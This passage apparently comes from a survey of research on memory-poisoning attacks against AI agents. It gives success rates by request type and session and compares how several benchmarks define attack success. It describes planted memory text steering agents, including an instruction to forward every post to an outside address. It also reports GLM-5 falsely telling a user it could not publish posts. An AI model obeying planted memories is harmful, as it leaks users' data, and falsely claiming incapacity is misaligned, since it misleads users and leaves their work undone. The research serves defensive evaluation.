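The success rate showed no steady decline over the five sessions. That is unsurprising, since the memory file and the request stayed the same.

A second experiment on two of the models varied the request. The researchers made four copies of each poisoned workspace and gave each copy a different task:

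| Later request | GLM-5 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| The original request | 4 of 6 | 16 of 28 |
| The same request in other words | 5 of 6 | 15 of 28 |
| A different action on the same subject | 0 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| An unrelated request | 0 of 6 | 0 of 28 |

The planted text was in the prompt every time, but it took effect only when the user asked for the same kind of action again. It failed in all 34 attempts with other kinds of requests, though that is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 8%. Xu and colleagues therefore treat their main rates for stored text as an upper limit for everyday use. A tester who asked only which account pays Norgate would overestimate the risk to Ana's other requests, such as one for the supplier's address.

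Repeating a request can also make an attack appear to fade. When the researchers moved the memory attacks to Hermes, the success rate of stored-text attacks on Qwen3-235B fell from 67% in the first session to 33% in the fifth. The planted memory was still intact, but the agent had found its own earlier replies in the workspace and treated the work as done. Restoring the workspace before each session avoids this.

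### Common misreadings

"Attack success rate" has a different meaning in each of these benchmarks, so their headline figures can't go side by side.

| Source | What counts as success | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| *MemoryDojo* | The agent obeys in the session where the text arrives | All runs |
| Wang and colleagues | The agent adopts the attacker's choice in a later session | Later tasks run after the agent kept the rule |
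| Chen and colleagues | The agent stores, recalls and adopts the text, with the intended consequence | All cases |
| Xu and colleagues | The stored text takes effect in at least one of five later sessions | All memory attacks |

The most common mistake is to quote a conditional rate as an end-to-end one. Wang and colleagues report that agents followed injected rules in 59% to 76% of later tasks, counting only rules the agents had already kept. If a system kept one rule in ten, the end-to-end rate would be 6% to 8%. The gap was even larger for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Pulipaka and colleagues' test.

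A high storage rate can also be misleading. *MemoryDojo* counts a planted text as stored or retrieved even if only a fragment of its meaning survives, so Graphiti's storage rate of 98.4% doesn't mean that a complete instruction was available to nearly every later search.

Finally, a low attack rate may come with failures on the user's own tasks. In one of Xu and colleagues' cases, a planted memory told GLM-5 to send a copy of every published post to an outside address. In the later session, the agent sent nothing to that address, but it also falsely told the user that it could not publish posts, and left the user's posts unpublished.
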